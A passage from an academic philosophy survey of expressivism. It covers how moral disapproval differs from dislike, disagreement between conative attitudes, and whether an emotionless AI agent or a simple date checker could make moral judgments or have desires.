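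## What separates moral disapproval from dislike

A sports fan who boos her team for playing badly has a negative attitude towards the team, but she may well agree with someone who thinks the players have done nothing morally wrong. Björnsson and McPherson use this example to introduce what they call the specification problem. Expressivists explain moral disagreement as a clash of attitudes, so they have to say which attitudes are the moral ones. They cannot define moral disapproval as disapproval of something *as morally wrong*, because the thought that something is wrong is what they are trying to explain.

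The same problem arises for the AI agent. It might be in a state of opposition to backdating without judging that backdating is wrong, just as the fan does not judge that her team is wicked.

### Alston's dilemma and Miller's question

In 1968 Alston considered several ways to distinguish moral attitudes from others. The simplest is that a person with a moral attitude is also prepared to make a moral judgment. Alston thinks this gets the cases right, because dogs and small children can't make moral judgments and nobody credits them with moral attitudes. But the distinction would be circular for an expressivist who has defined a moral judgment as the expression of a moral attitude.

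Stevenson's appeal to indignation and guilt only postpones the circle, according to Alston. Remorse, indignation and moral admiration feel very different, so no common feeling marks them as moral. What distinguishes remorse from embarrassment, he thinks, is that the remorseful person is prepared to judge that she did wrong. (Gibbard denies this about guilt.)

An expressivist could instead distinguish moral attitudes by the reasons that bear on them. A neighbour's opposition to a man driving at 80 miles an hour would be moral if only facts about other people's interests were relevant to whether it is justified. This avoids the circle, but it conflicts with Stevenson's view that what counts as a reason depends on the attitudes of the people arguing. On Stevenson's view, the danger to a child would count in favour of the driving for someone who thought it good to run over children. The proposal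 implies that this person is mistaken about what is relevant. Alston also suspected that anyone who limits moral reasons like this is taking a moral position rather than explaining the word "moral". A believer who thinks that only God's will matters seems to have moral attitudes too.

Alexander Miller named this the moral attitude problem in 2003 and raised it against Blackburn. As Kauppinen explains, Miller imagines someone who fits a proposed definition and asks, "But is she moralizing?" A woman may dislike Wagner's music on aesthetic grounds, approve of her dislike and resist any pressure to give it up. She seems to hold a value in Blackburn's sense, but not a moral one. Miller thinks it does not help to add to the definition that the person demands the same attitude of others. Someone who judges murder wrong would not be satisfied if other people merely found it ugly. She wants them to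 disapprove of it *morally*, so the definition now contains the word it was supposed to define. Blackburn could answer that she wants others to share her whole pattern of hostility, including hostility to people who are indifferent, but someone who is snobbish about opera can have that pattern too.

Kauppinen thinks these definitions leave out the authority of moral judgments. People treat a moral demand as one they must not ignore, whatever they want, and it can exclude other considerations from their deliberation.

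### Merli's two constraints

The obvious repair is to describe the moral attitude in more detail. Merli (2008), in *Expressivism and the Limits of Moral Disagreement*, argues that this leads to the opposite mistake. As Björnsson and McPherson present his argument, an account must exclude aesthetic distaste and the fan's annoyance without excluding real moral judges, and each detail that helps with one of these tasks makes the other harder. For example, Kantians and consequentialists disagree about which acts are wrong, so an account on which one of these camps makes no judgments of wrongness must be mistaken.

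Expressivists can account for unusual individuals, such as people who call things wrong but don't care. They can say that these people mean to talk about the same thing as their neighbours, who do care. That explanation isn't available in Merli's cases, which concern whole communities with no such neighbours.

### Moral Twin Earth and its reversal

Merli uses his cases to turn one of the expressivists' own arguments against them. In 1952 R. M. Hare imagined missionaries meeting cannibals who use a word to commend things, much as we use "good", but apply it to acts of violence and cruelty. Hare thought we should translate the word as "good" and say the cannibals and the missionaries disagree about what is good. If the word's meaning lay in the kinds of acts it applied to, they would mean different things by their words and would not be disagreeing.

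Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed the idea in the 1990s against Richard Boyd, a moral realist. Boyd held that moral words refer to whatever properties causally regulate people's use of them, and he suggested that "good" refers to what promotes human flourishing. Horgan and Timmons described a planet, Moral Twin Earth, where people use moral words to guide and criticise conduct as we do, but different properties regulate that use. On Boyd's theory, a human who calls an act wrong and a Twin Earther who denies it are talking about different things, yet they seem to disagree about morality. Expressivists conclude that the practical role of moral words matters more than any property the words refer to.

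Björnsson reports two objections to this argument in *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk*. The first is that intuitions about such remote cases may be poor evidence about meaning. The second is that a cognitivist can agree that the practical role of the words explains the disagreement but deny that this role is part of their meaning.

Merli considers two peoples whose judgments play the same practical role but involve different kinds of attitude. If the two peoples still seem to disagree about morality, then no particular kind of attitude is essential to moral judgment, just as no particular property is.

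### Contempt without resentment, prevention without blame

Björnsson and McPherson describe a society much like ours, in which people use "wrong" to criticise and to coordinate, and argue over much the same acts as we do. But their judgments go with contempt for wrongdoers and shame at their own wrongdoing, rather than resentment and guilt. Suppose a clerk there calls it wrong to backdate an inspection record, and would despise a colleague who did it. A clerk from our society who also calls it wrong seems to agree with him, but on Gibbard's analysis they do not agree, because only the second clerk accepts norms for guilt and resentment.

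A defender of Gibbard might reply that societies governed by shame differ from ours in many other ways, so the case is less simple than it looks. Björnsson and McPherson allow that the people they describe sometimes feel guilt and resentment, but say these feelings are not connected with the word "wrong" closely enough to be part of its meaning. They add that if such a society is even possible, Gibbard's analysis fails as an account of the concept.

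Gibbard could loosen his account by saying that someone who judges an act wrong plans for sanctions of some kind, such as resentment, contempt or a fine. But in another imaginary society, people who judge an act wrong plan only to prevent it. A clerk there would tell the manager what could happen to the people relying on the date, and point out that colleagues might become less willing to work with him. If he backdated the record anyway, nobody would punish him. Björnsson and McPherson count a refusal to work with him as a sanction only if its purpose is to punish him or teach him a lesson. They think that this society shares our concept of wrongness but has different ideas about how to deal with wrongdoers. If so, being for *blaming*, Schroeder's main example, is not essential to the concept either.

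The prevention-only society is the less convincing case, since people also plan to prevent fires. The clerk's response seems moral mostly because she reasons with the manager, and people don't reason with fires.

Blackburn can accept both societies, because he allows that people may express an ethic through disdain or administrative controls. But this makes his account too broad. A woman may disdain a colleague's habit of quoting himself, and even take steps to prevent it, without thinking it immoral. Blackburn could exclude her by requiring moral judges to be hostile to people who do not share their attitude. But the people in the prevention-only society may have no such hostility, in which case he would exclude them too.

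### Taste and inference

Harold looks for the difference between moral disapproval and dislike in how people reason with their attitudes rather than in the accompanying emotions. He calls an attitude compliant if the person who holds it should give it up once they disapprove of it, and recalcitrant if they need not. Adam's condemnation of torture is compliant, while Betty's preference for Ogilby is recalcitrant.

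He explains the difference by arguing that first-hand experience has a special authority in matters of taste. A person may reasonably believe a critic who says a painting is beautiful, but if she then sees it and finds it ugly, her experience overrides the critic's word. Experience doesn't have this authority in moral matters. People can condemn the torture at Abu Ghraib without having seen it, and someone who watched an act and found it good might be right to discount her own impression.

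Harold applies the test to a case that Blackburn uses to show that moral and aesthetic revulsion can blend. An advertising company planned to launch into space a disk that would look as large as the moon and display slogans. A viewer might go on finding the disk beautiful even though she disapproved of any culture that would launch it. Harold would call her admiration aesthetic because it does not give way to her disapproval.

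Harold admits that prudential attitudes are compliant too, so he suggests another difference: only moral attitudes entitle a person to conclude that everyone ought to share them. A man who thinks it unwise to put his savings into a restaurant need not think that richer people should feel the same about their own savings. But attitudes about etiquette may pass both tests. Someone who minds when the fork is on the wrong side should stop minding if she decides that it is silly to mind, and until then she may think that everyone at the table ought to mind. Harold's proposal therefore separates morality from taste better than it separates morality from everything else. It also requires no feeling, since an agent would have a compliant attitude if it stopped opposing backdating when it came to disapprove of its own opposition.

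Moral disagreements also differ from disagreements of taste in whether anyone seems to be at fault. If you think chocolate is delicious and I don't, neither of us seems to be at fault, but in a moral disagreement at least one person seems to be. Eriksson draws a dilemma from this in *Expressivism, Attitudinal Complexity and Two Senses of Disagreement in Attitude* (2016). If clashes of attitude are faultless, they are a poor model of moral disagreement, and if they involve fault, they are a poor model of disagreement about chocolate. Expressivists who want to explain both therefore need more than one kind of clash.

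### Kauppinen's appeal to origins

Kauppinen thinks expressivists should define the moral attitude by the process that typically produces it. In his example, Paul helps John move house and drags John's new television up the stairs. When Paul moves, John refuses to help because he would rather stay home and watch the television. Following Adam Smith, Kauppinen describes how a bystander with nothing at stake comes to disapprove of John. She imagines being in Paul's place and finds that she would be angry. She then corrects for anything that might distort her reaction, such as her friendship with Paul or a factual mistake on Paul's part. If she finds that any informed and unbiased person in Paul's place would be angry, she comes to disapprove of John morally.

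The bystander simulates an emotion. She sets aside her personal biases and feeds an imagined situation into the system that produces her own emotions. The result resembles anger but does not move her to act as anger would. The account is not circular, because one can be angry without making a moral judgment. If an act has no victim who could be angry, as with some cruelty to animals, she simulates the reaction of an onlooker or of someone acting on the animal's behalf. Kauppinen accepts that people also make moral judgments in a rage or without any emotion, but he thinks these count as moral only because they depend on judgments formed in the usual way, through simulation.

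Against this, Björnsson and McPherson imagine a society whose members identify with everyone an act affects and weigh all their preferences, without simulating any emotion. Their judgments are otherwise like ours, and they feel anger and guilt as we do. It seems we could argue with them about whether backdating is wrong. If so, moral judgment does not depend on simulated emotion, even across a whole society. A being without emotions might be able to weigh preferences this way, though it presumably could not simulate anger.

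### Five features of a typical judgment

In their own answer, published in 2014, Björnsson and McPherson do not look for conditions that every moral judgment must meet. They describe what typical judgments of wrongness are like, and then explain why people also accept less typical ones. Suppose an inspector discovers that the manager has backdated the record, and judges that this was wrong. If her judgment is typical, it has five features:

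- Aversion. Other things being equal, she prefers that people not do such things, and wishes that the manager had not done it.
- Personal-level acceptance. The act does not merely strike her as wrong, in the way that an oar in water looks bent to someone who believes it is straight. She accepts that it was wrong.
- Engagement. She treats her grounds as grounds for other people to agree with her, and she is disposed to argue with those who do not.
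- Distinctive grounds. She believes that the manager intentionally harmed others or put them at risk, or that he crossed a boundary that helps to sustain cooperation.
- Social hostility. She is disposed to feel and act against him, which could mean anything from withholding a favour to shunning him or worse.

When a theatre critic thinks an actor ruined a play, her attitude may have the first three features, so the last two do most to distinguish moral judgments. The grounds can cover even private acts. If a community expects a god to punish everyone for one member's impurity, a private impure act threatens everybody.

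Social hostility is often conditional. The inspector may be ready to trust the manager less unless he apologises, and if she tells him so, she is in effect demanding an apology. Her hostility also extends to people who see nothing wrong with what he did. Unlike Gibbard's judge, who thinks that resentment would be warranted, the inspector is simply disposed to be hostile and doesn't need a view about whether hostility is warranted.

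### What holds the features together

Björnsson and McPherson suggest that the five features reinforce one another, because together they help people cooperate. Hostility towards cheats discourages cheating, because hostility can turn violent and people try not to provoke it. But confronting a cheat alone is risky. Someone who also presses bystanders to share her hostility discourages cheating more strongly and lowers the risk to each person who objects.

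A cheat who shows guilt gives others reason to think he already feels some pressure to stop. This softens their hostility, which encourages people to learn to feel guilty. Aversion makes the judge herself less likely to cheat, and therefore a more reliable partner. Acceptance and engagement help because the conditions for cooperation are complicated, so people need to reason about them together and let their conclusions shape their attitudes.

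Aesthetic judgments lack this support. They rest mainly on how things look or sound, and they lead to choices about which films to see or which artists to support. People seldom rely on one another's taste to cooperate, so hostility over taste would do little to protect cooperation. All this is a conjecture about human psychology, and Björnsson and McPherson acknowledge that their argument for it is largely armchair reasoning.

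### Why the parties need not share an attitude

If moral discussion serves to align people's attitudes and expectations, it helps to include people whose attitudes only roughly resemble the typical ones, because argument and social pressure may bring them closer. Björnsson and McPherson therefore expect typical moral judges to be lenient about what they count as a judgment of wrongness.

This explains the reactions that Merli exploited. People accept the society of contempt and shame because its hostility just takes a different form. They accept the prevention-only society because it still discourages wrongdoing, but they would not accept a word that had nothing to do with discouraging anything. Philippa Foot imagined a man who claims that clasping one's hands three times a day is good in itself, whatever comes of it. We hesitate to call this a moral view, and our moral arguments would probably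 not move him. We waver over people who think that harm matters only when it befalls a chosen elite, because it is unclear how far argument could move them.

Two people can disagree about whether backdating is wrong without sharing any one type of attitude. Björnsson and McPherson go further and allow that some states are moral judgments even without any distinctive non-cognitive attitude, because these states rest on typical moral grounds and respond to moral argument. They still call their view non-cognitivist. They say judgments of wrongness are united by their resemblance to states with a practical function, not by a common content.

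### Objections to the answer

Nicholas Sturgeon had already asked how two people can disagree if they share neither a content nor an attitude. In his later chapter, Björnsson argues that a clash of attitudes is the wrong test for disagreement. Two people may each want to buy the same flat, though neither would object if the seller chose the other. Their desires conflict, but it is unclear that they disagree about anything. Conversely, one person may think that it would be morally better to do something, while another thinks that it makes no moral difference. They disagree, although the second does not object to what the first prefers.

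Björnsson considers a different test, on which one claim contradicts another if fully accepting the first involves rejecting the second. Suppose the clerk from the society of contempt and shame says that backdating is *not* wrong. The inspector could not accept this without giving up her own judgment, whatever emotions accompany his judgment. The test seems right, but it applies only once she has translated his word as "wrong", so it depends on the account of when to translate it that way.

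That account explains why people *count* a state as a moral judgment, but someone may object that people could be wrong to do so. It might be useful to reason with a being as if it made moral judgments when it made none. Björnsson and McPherson would answer that people respond to the kind of state a judge is in, not to the benefits of reasoning with a particular judge. We attribute moral views to the dead and to people too stubborn to change their minds, though nobody can hope to coordinate with them. If moral judgments are a kind that interests us because of its function, as hearts and cars are, there may also be no deeper fact for us to get wrong. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves borderline cases without a definite answer.

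The account does better with Alston's dilemma. It limits the grounds of only typical moral judgments, so a person with unusual grounds need not be misusing a concept. It also distinguishes the sports fan's reaction to a bad pass from moral disapproval. She may have the aversion and the hostility, and she may argue about the game at length, but a bad pass neither harms anyone in the relevant way nor threatens cooperation. If a player lost the match on purpose, the fan's anger would be much closer to a moral judgment.

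### A judge with some of the features and no emotion

Suppose the agent is affectless in the strong sense. Björnsson and McPherson define four of the five features without mentioning emotion. Aversion is a preference, acceptance and engagement are matters of reasoning, and the grounds are beliefs or perceptions about harm and cooperation. Only social hostility is partly emotional, and the agent could have the practical part. It could refuse the manager's signature until he explained himself, and do the same to a deputy who dismissed the matter. It would resemble the prevention-only society far more than Foot's hand-clasper, so on this account its judgments have a good claim to count as moral, though not as typical moral judgments. An agent that was affectless only in the weak sense could come closer to typical ones if it had states that worked as anger and guilt do.

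An agent that also had no preference against backdating would be a harder case. Björnsson and McPherson note that people are more willing to attribute moral judgments to one unmoved person among normal judges than to a whole society that applied the word "wrong" out of curiosity. They treat the individual as an incomplete or damaged member of the kind, in the way that a wrecked car is still a car. An artificial heart also counts as a heart, though less clearly, because its makers intended it to be one and it is similar enough to a natural heart. By the same reasoning, an unmoved machine that took part in human moral discussion would have a better claim to be making moral judgments than a planet of such machines would, even if their internal states were identical. People who think moral judgment depends only on the judge's internal states will reject this conclusion.

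In a being without emotion, each feature may also be more likely to occur without the others. Someone who argues earnestly that backdating is wrong probably has some aversion to it, in part because she can feel guilt and has reason to fear other people's hostility. A being that felt no guilt and had nothing to fear from anyone would lack these connections, and its features might have separate causes. Its skill in moral argument would then be weak evidence that it was averse to anything, and an investigator would have to test for each feature separately.

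## Whether the state must be conative at all

Most of the expressivist theories so far centre on a conative state. Someone who judges backdating wrong is averse to it, plans against it, or favours blaming people who do it. Núñez argues that a normative judgment cannot consist in a conative state. His argument is about ought judgments in general, so it may work less well against theories of specifically moral judgment.

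### The chess game

Jack is playing chess against Sally, and all he wants is to win. He thinks chess players ought to make the move that gives them the best chance of winning, and he sees that Sally will win if she castles. So he judges that she ought to castle, though he does not want her to at all.

The simplest conative theory holds that judging that someone ought to do something is wanting them to do it, where "wanting" stands for whichever conative state the theory uses. On that theory, Jack cannot make the judgment he has just made. Núñez explains the judgment using John Broome's idea that an "ought" can belong to someone. If Jack says that Chester, a known cheat, ought to get kicked out of the tournament, he means that the officials ought to see to it. But when he says that Sally ought to castle, the "ought" belongs only to her, and Jack can consistently think that he ought to stop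 her. Such judgments, which philosophers call agent-relative, are common. For example, many people think that parents ought to put their own children first, and a mother who thinks so need not want rival parents to succeed.

An expressivist could instead say that the attitude is about the person making the judgment. Jack's judgment would then be a desire that he *himself* castle if he is ever in a position like Sally's, which he does want. But Judy, who is watching the game, thinks people ought to let others win, so she judges that Sally ought not to castle. On the revised theory, she wants *herself* not to castle in such a position. Jack and Judy disagree about what Sally ought to do, yet both can get what they want. Núñez compares this with an example from Blackburn. A married couple disagree if one intends that they allow smoking in their house and the other intends that they forbid it,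 but two people with separate houses don't disagree if each intends a different rule for their own house.

Conative theories therefore face a dilemma. If Jack's and Judy's attitudes are about the same thing, they are wrong about Jack, and if each attitude is about the person who has it, Jack and Judy have nothing to disagree about.

### Hare, Gibbard and Schroeder

R. M. Hare held that moral claims prescribe how everyone is to act in a certain kind of situation. Núñez takes him to suggest that the matching state of mind is a preference that everyone act that way. This gives Jack and Judy something to disagree about, but Jack has no such preference, since he doesn't want Sally to castle and may not care what other players do.

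Hare's best reply is that chess advice is not morality. Someone who thinks backdating is wrong normally does prefer that nobody do it. But some moral judgments are like Jack's. A prosecutor may think that the manager's lawyer has a duty to defend him as well as she can, and still hope that she does it badly. Hare could say that the prosecutor weakly prefers that lawyers do their duty, but that his wish to win outweighs this preference. That is plausible for most prosecutors, but Hare needs it to be true of all of them.

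Gibbard tried to avoid both problems by having Jack and Judy each plan for *being Sally*. Núñez replies by substituting beliefs for the plans. Jack and Judy do not disagree when he believes that he would castle if he were Sally and she believes that she would not if she were Sally. Ayars (2022), in *Deciding for Others*, makes a similar point. No one person could truthfully say both "I'm happy" and "I'm not" at once, but if you say the first and I say the second, we have not contradicted each other.

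Gibbard can answer that Jack and Judy disagree simply about what to do if one is Sally. Núñez thinks the question "what to do?" is incomplete until we say who is to act. A mother can decide where her child is to go to school, but nobody can decide what to do without deciding it for some person or group. Gibbard might then say that people *treat* clashing plans as disagreements because they benefit from thinking problems through together. That may be true, but it is weaker than the claim he wanted. His plans also become stranger when the judgment is about a group. *Expressivism and Collectives* points out that, on his account, the thought that the United States ought not to have invaded Iraq is a plan for what to do in the circumstances facing the United States.

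On Schroeder's theory, it matters who does the blaming. If Jack's judgment is supposed to consist in being for *everyone's* blaming Sally unless she castles, that description does not fit him, because he wants nobody to blame her. If Jack is for his own blaming of Sally and Judy is for her own, they again have nothing to disagree about. Núñez thinks Schroeder favours this second version.

For moral judgments, though, Schroeder could choose the first version and do better than Hare. The prosecutor may hope that the lawyer defends the manager badly and still be for everyone's blaming the lawyer if she does. He can therefore judge that she has a duty without wanting her to fulfill it, and he disagrees with anyone who is for not blaming her. This reply fails for people who think an act is wrong but are not for anyone's blaming anybody, and it doesn't help with chess.

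### Deciding for other people

Ayars proposes that judging that someone should do something is *deciding* that they do it. She begins with cases in which one person lets another decide for them. Suppose you ask a friend who knows the menu to choose for you, and she says, "You should get the burrito." If all goes well, her decision produces an intention in you and you order it, though your friend may not care at all what you eat. Ayars thinks that people are in the same kind of state when they judge what strangers and enemies should do, even if those people will never hear of it. Such a decision doesn't fulfill its function, but it isn't defective, just as a true belief isn't defective because it never guides anyone's action.

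On this view, Jack has decided for Sally that she castle, and Judy has decided for her that she not castle, so they disagree about Sally even if Jack does not want her to castle. This raises a problem because a person's decisions must be jointly possible. If only one burrito is left, your friend cannot coherently decide both that you get it and that she gets it. Likewise, Jack cannot coherently judge both that Sally ought to castle and that he ought to stop her. Ayars accepts this consequence, and thinks it may be an advantage of her theory that it makes egoism incoherent, at least when egoism requires rivals to get the same thing. Each rival can still coherently judge that both ought to *try* to get it.

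Núñez replies with an example in which a child is drowning and two people are standing nearby. Either could easily save him, though they cannot both do so, and neither will move because neither wants to get wet. Nothing would stop either of them from succeeding, so each ought to save the child, not just try to. This verdict seems right, and it makes the incoherence that Ayars accepts look like a problem. Núñez also objects that a decision about someone else seems to have no effect in the mind of the person who makes it.

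Bernard (2025), in *Normative Disagreement for Expressivists*, proposes a different test: judgments disagree if they cannot jointly bring about mental states in a particular agent. This seems to give the right results in the chess game. Jack's judgment would lead Sally to intend to castle and Judy's would lead her to intend not to, and Sally cannot coherently intend both. Jack's judgment that he ought to stop her would affect his own mental states, so it need not conflict with his judgment about her. The test is weakest in assuming that a private thought about a stranger has the function of changing the stranger's mind. Bernard takes from John MacFarlane the example of the ancient Greeks and Indians, who disagreed about whether to burn or bury the dead before either people knew what the other thought.

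An AI agent that advises a company's staff is often in the position of the friend with the menu. To decide for the staff in Ayars's sense, it would have to settle what each of them is to do and make sure that all its decisions could be carried out together. It would make a mistake, for example, if it decided that two clerks should each take the inspector's last free appointment. But it would not have to want either clerk to follow its advice.

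### Feelings and special states

If normative judgments are not conative, they might be feelings. Núñez argues that people do not disagree just by having different feelings, because people disagree when they give conflicting answers to a question. We answer a question about how things are by believing something, and a question about what to bring about by intending something, but we answer neither kind of question by having a feeling. If you love cooking and hate washing up, and I love washing up and hate cooking, we may get on very well. Or suppose the thought of going to a party repels you and the thought of staying at home repels me. If we both believe that we will go and both intend to, it is hard to say what we disagree about. One person can even be repelled by both prospects without being incoherent, whereas nobody can coherently judge both that he ought to go and that he ought not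 to.

Perhaps only opposite feelings about the same thing clash, such as love and hatred of the same person. Núñez doubts that even these must clash, since people enjoy films that frighten them and can be both happy and sad that a friend got the job they themselves wanted. Being repelled by backdating and being attracted to *not* backdating would also both count as judging that one ought not to backdate. Yet even if opposite feelings did clash, only the first would clash with being attracted to backdating, because only the first is its opposite. Ayer could accept all this, because he denied that people ever really dispute about values.

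The judgment might instead be a special state, such as Gibbard's norm acceptance, with no direction of fit of its own. Núñez considers a version made of an intention to follow the norm oneself, a desire to avow it, and standing disgust when others break it. The intention is about oneself and the disgust is a feeling, so neither explains disagreement. The desire to avow is more promising, because Michael Ridge holds that two people disagree if they would sincerely give incompatible advice. But suppose that two men would each try to persuade Susie to have dinner with him tonight, and neither has thought about whom she *ought* to join. There seems to be nothing they disagree about. (Ridge could reply that persuading Susie to come is not yet advising her to.)

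Núñez thinks that combining the parts does not help, because none of them can include wanting Sally to castle. An expressivist may insist that this kind of disagreement is just the acceptance of conflicting norms. Núñez grants that this could be true but says that it explains nothing. That seems fair, since the theory was supposed to explain disagreement.

### Judgments defined by their role

Sebastian Köhler, a conceptual role expressivist, holds that a normative judgment is a belief rather than a desire, plan or feeling, and that its conceptual role determines which belief it is. A state's conceptual role is its functional role, including how it interacts with other states in reasoning. The belief that there is beer in the fridge has its content partly because seeing beer in the fridge produces it. The belief that backdating is wrong gets its content from its place in reasoning and from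 how it regulates intentions and reactions such as resentment, rather than from tracking a property of wrongness.

This fits Jack's case, because a belief can regulate other attitudes without being a desire. His belief about Sally may make him think less of her play if she fails to castle, and may affect how he would play her position himself. Köhler's examples include a person who thinks she ought to have gone to a different college. She can't change that now, but the thought may rule out intentions based on the kind of faulty reasoning that led to her choice.

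Schroeder's objection about "not" was that expressivists needed an endless supply of conflicting attitudes, but Köhler needs only beliefs. A state counts as the belief that backdating is wrong partly because it tends to drive out the belief that backdating is not wrong, and partly because it combines with "if backdating is wrong, then getting a colleague to backdate is wrong" to produce the belief that getting a colleague to do it is wrong. Factual beliefs work in the same way. Köhler admits that showing how one state *could* both figure in reasoning like this and direct action is only a first step.

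Núñez could repeat his question here, because the fact that one belief drives out another in one person's mind does not yet explain why two people who hold those beliefs disagree. Köhler can answer that people disagree when their beliefs have inconsistent contents, however the beliefs got those contents. This answer is better than naming a special attitude, because it relies on a general account of belief. But it works only if beliefs put people in disagreement because of their role in reasoning, and Núñez thinks they do so because they are supposed to fit the world.

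Hengst (2022), in *Expressing Moral Belief*, combines Köhler's view with Schwitzgebel's account of attitudes as dispositions, and brings back a desire-like state. In his simplified example, to believe that murder is wrong is to be *disposed* to be for blaming for murder, so a person could keep the belief while too exhausted to be for anything. This view does not obviously escape the dilemma, since it still matters whose blaming the state is about.

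Hengst also uses the expressivists' argument about motivation against them. If moral judgments motivate by themselves, and motivation requires both a belief and a desire, then moral judgments cannot be desires alone or beliefs alone. He leaves open whether expressivists have a good answer.

A thinker could meet Köhler's conditions without feeling anything and without having a separate desire for each moral belief. It would need states that work like beliefs in reasoning, and some of these would also have to regulate what it intends. If the AI agent infers from a general rule that entering the false date is wrong, it isn't enough for the agent to state that conclusion. The same state must also affect whether it enters the date, so the agent needs intentions or something that works like them. If the role of a moral belief includes regulating guilt and resentment, the states of an agent without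 guilt or resentment could play only part of that role.

This view can reasonably still be called expressivism, because Köhler denies that the function of moral judgments is to represent how things are, though he makes the denial part of a theory of how beliefs get their contents. A realist could accept much of what he says about the role of moral judgments and add that moral beliefs also track moral facts. Köhler does give up Hume's idea that belief alone never motivates anyone, which was one of the main reasons people had for becoming expressivists.

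### "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it"

Some expressivists hold that "wrong" expresses disapproval. If moral sentences express disapproval just as factual sentences express belief, "murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" should sound as absurd as "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is", an example of Moore's paradox. Jack Woods argued in 2014 that moral sentences of this kind are generally acceptable. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023) tested this in four online experiments, reported in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*.

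In each one, native English speakers read sixteen sentences and said whether each made sense. The sentences concerned murder, volunteering, eating meat and "what she did", so that people's views about murder would not decide the results. Half the sentences denied that the speaker had the attitude ("I don't disapprove of it"), and half denied that someone else had it ("Bill doesn't disapprove of it"). The second kind should sound fine, so the gap between responses to the two kinds shows how odd the first-person sentences are.

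| Experiment | What it compared | Recruited | Analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | "wrong" and "common", each with "don't think" | 80 | 49 | No significant difference in the gap |
| Study 1 | "don't think" and "don't disapprove", both with "wrong" | 80 | 48 | People accepted "I don't disapprove" about half the time |
| Study 2 | The same, adding "under any circumstance" | 100 | 53 | People accepted it less than half the time |
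| Study 3 | The same, adding "that's my opinion" | 60 | 54 | People accepted it less than half the time |

In Studies 1 to 3, people accepted the first-person sentences significantly less often than the others, but the gap was smaller for "disapprove" than for "think" (p < 0.001 for both findings in each study). Study 2 tested whether people took "wrong" to allow exceptions, and the gap for "disapprove" did not differ significantly from that in Study 1 (p = 0.83). Study 3 tested whether they took "murder is wrong" to report what society thinks. The gap for "disapprove" was significantly wider than in Study 1 (p = 0.002), so some people who accepted the sentence in Study 1 probably read it that way.

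These three studies probably exaggerate the difference between "think" and "disapprove". Soria-Ruiz and Franzén excluded 85 of 240 participants for accepting too many first-person "think" sentences or rejecting too many third-person ones. They meant to remove people who were not paying attention, but this also selected people who find the first-person "think" sentences odd.

The experiments support a link in English between calling something wrong and conveying disapproval of it. So people who read the agent's "That would be wrong" will probably think the agent disapproves. But the participants were judging sentences, and a speaker such as the lying manager can call something wrong without disapproving of it. The results also don't settle what disapproval is. If "I disapprove of it" often just means "I think it's wrong", cognitivists too would expect the test sentence to sound odd.

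Soria-Ruiz and Franzén add that "Murder is wrong, but I nevertheless plan to do it" sounds acceptable to them, though they did not test this. That counts against the idea that "wrong" expresses a plan not to do the act, but not against Gibbard's account of "wrong", because a person can plan to commit a murder and also plan to feel guilty about it.

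## Whether wanting requires feeling

Expressivists who centre their theories on a conative state can usually describe it without mentioning feeling, so it seems that an AI agent that feels nothing could still oppose backdating. But some philosophers think a being cannot want anything unless it can feel pleasure, and others think a being without consciousness has no attitudes at all. If either group is right, the agent cannot be averse to backdating, however reliably it refuses to do it.

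### A date checker and five theories of desire

The date checker is a hypothetical program much simpler than the agent. It compares the dates in the maintenance files with the inspector's log. When it finds a mismatch, it predicts which of a few actions, such as changing the date itself or sending the clerk a message, is most likely to get the date corrected, and takes that action. It feels nothing. It also does not learn, because its programmers fixed its settings before installing it. Whether it wants the dates to be correct depends on what wanting is.

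The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls the action-based theory of desire the most widely held. On Michael Smith's version, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. If the theory left out belief, it would imply that a woman who stutters wants to stutter. On Smith's version, the checker wants correct dates if its predictions count as beliefs. Dennis Stampe objected that the theory counts too many dispositions as desires. A nervous tennis player may believe that serving a certain way will make her double fault, and the belief may dispose her to serve that way, though she does not want to double fault. Some action theorists reply that a desire must have the *function* of producing the action, and her belief does not have that function. The checker meets this condition too, if a function can come from programmers as well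 as from evolution.

Pleasure-based theories imply the opposite. On a simple version, wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true and displeasure when it seems false. The checker feels neither, so on this view it wants nothing.

Timothy Schroeder (not the Mark Schroeder who proposed being for) bases his theory on neuroscience. He thinks that a single brain structure, the dopamine-releasing reward system, underlies the effects of desire on action, pleasure and attention. This system produces a kind of unconscious learning from rewards, and he concludes that to want something is to use representations of it to drive such learning. Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire*, add that desires commonly cause feelings and impulses to act but need not cause either. Addiction supports this view. As a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews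 points out, addicts can badly want a drug that they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy. The theory also implies that a creature could want things without being able to move or feel, which many people find hard to accept. On this theory, the checker has no desires because it does not learn, but it might acquire one if its programmers let it adjust itself and used corrected dates as its reward.

T. M. Scanlon describes desire in terms of attention. A person desires something, in his sense, if the thought of it keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, so that she keeps noticing what seems to count in favour of it. The checker detects mismatches but never considers reasons for correcting them, so it has no desire in this sense.

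Holistic theories require only enough of the typical features of desire, without making any one of them essential.

| Theory | What wanting correct dates requires | Whether the checker wants them |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A disposition to do what one believes will make the dates correct | Yes, if its predictions are beliefs |
| Pleasure | A disposition to feel pleasure at correct dates or displeasure at false ones | No |
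| Learning | Using representations of correct dates to drive learning from rewards | No, but a version that learned might |
| Attention | Having one's attention drawn repeatedly to reasons for correct dates | No |
| Holistic | Enough of the typical features of desire | Probably not, since it has so few |

Only the pleasure theory plainly requires feeling. Scanlon's might too, if seeing something in a favourable light is itself a feeling, but one can also read it as being about which considerations a being keeps returning to. The AI agent can discuss reasons for accurate records, so it might satisfy more of these theories than the checker, even if it feels no more than the checker does.

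### Vulcans and moral zombies

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers imagines philosophical Vulcans, named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They consciously perceive, think and act, but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. Chalmers thinks they could still have goals, such as advancing science or helping the people around them, because they could judge these goals important and act on that judgment. He accepts that some desires depend on feeling, such as the desire for a meal one expects to enjoy, but thinks others are based on judgments about what matters.

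Suppose a Vulcan inspector discovers that the manager has backdated the record. She feels no indignation, but she reports him, refuses to accept his signature and argues with the deputy who dismisses the matter. On Ayer's account she has made no moral judgment, and on Stevenson's fuller account she lacks half of the attitude. On the reduced version, she disapproves. She can also be for blaming the manager, if blaming is an action rather than a feeling, and she can plan to enter the true date if she were him.

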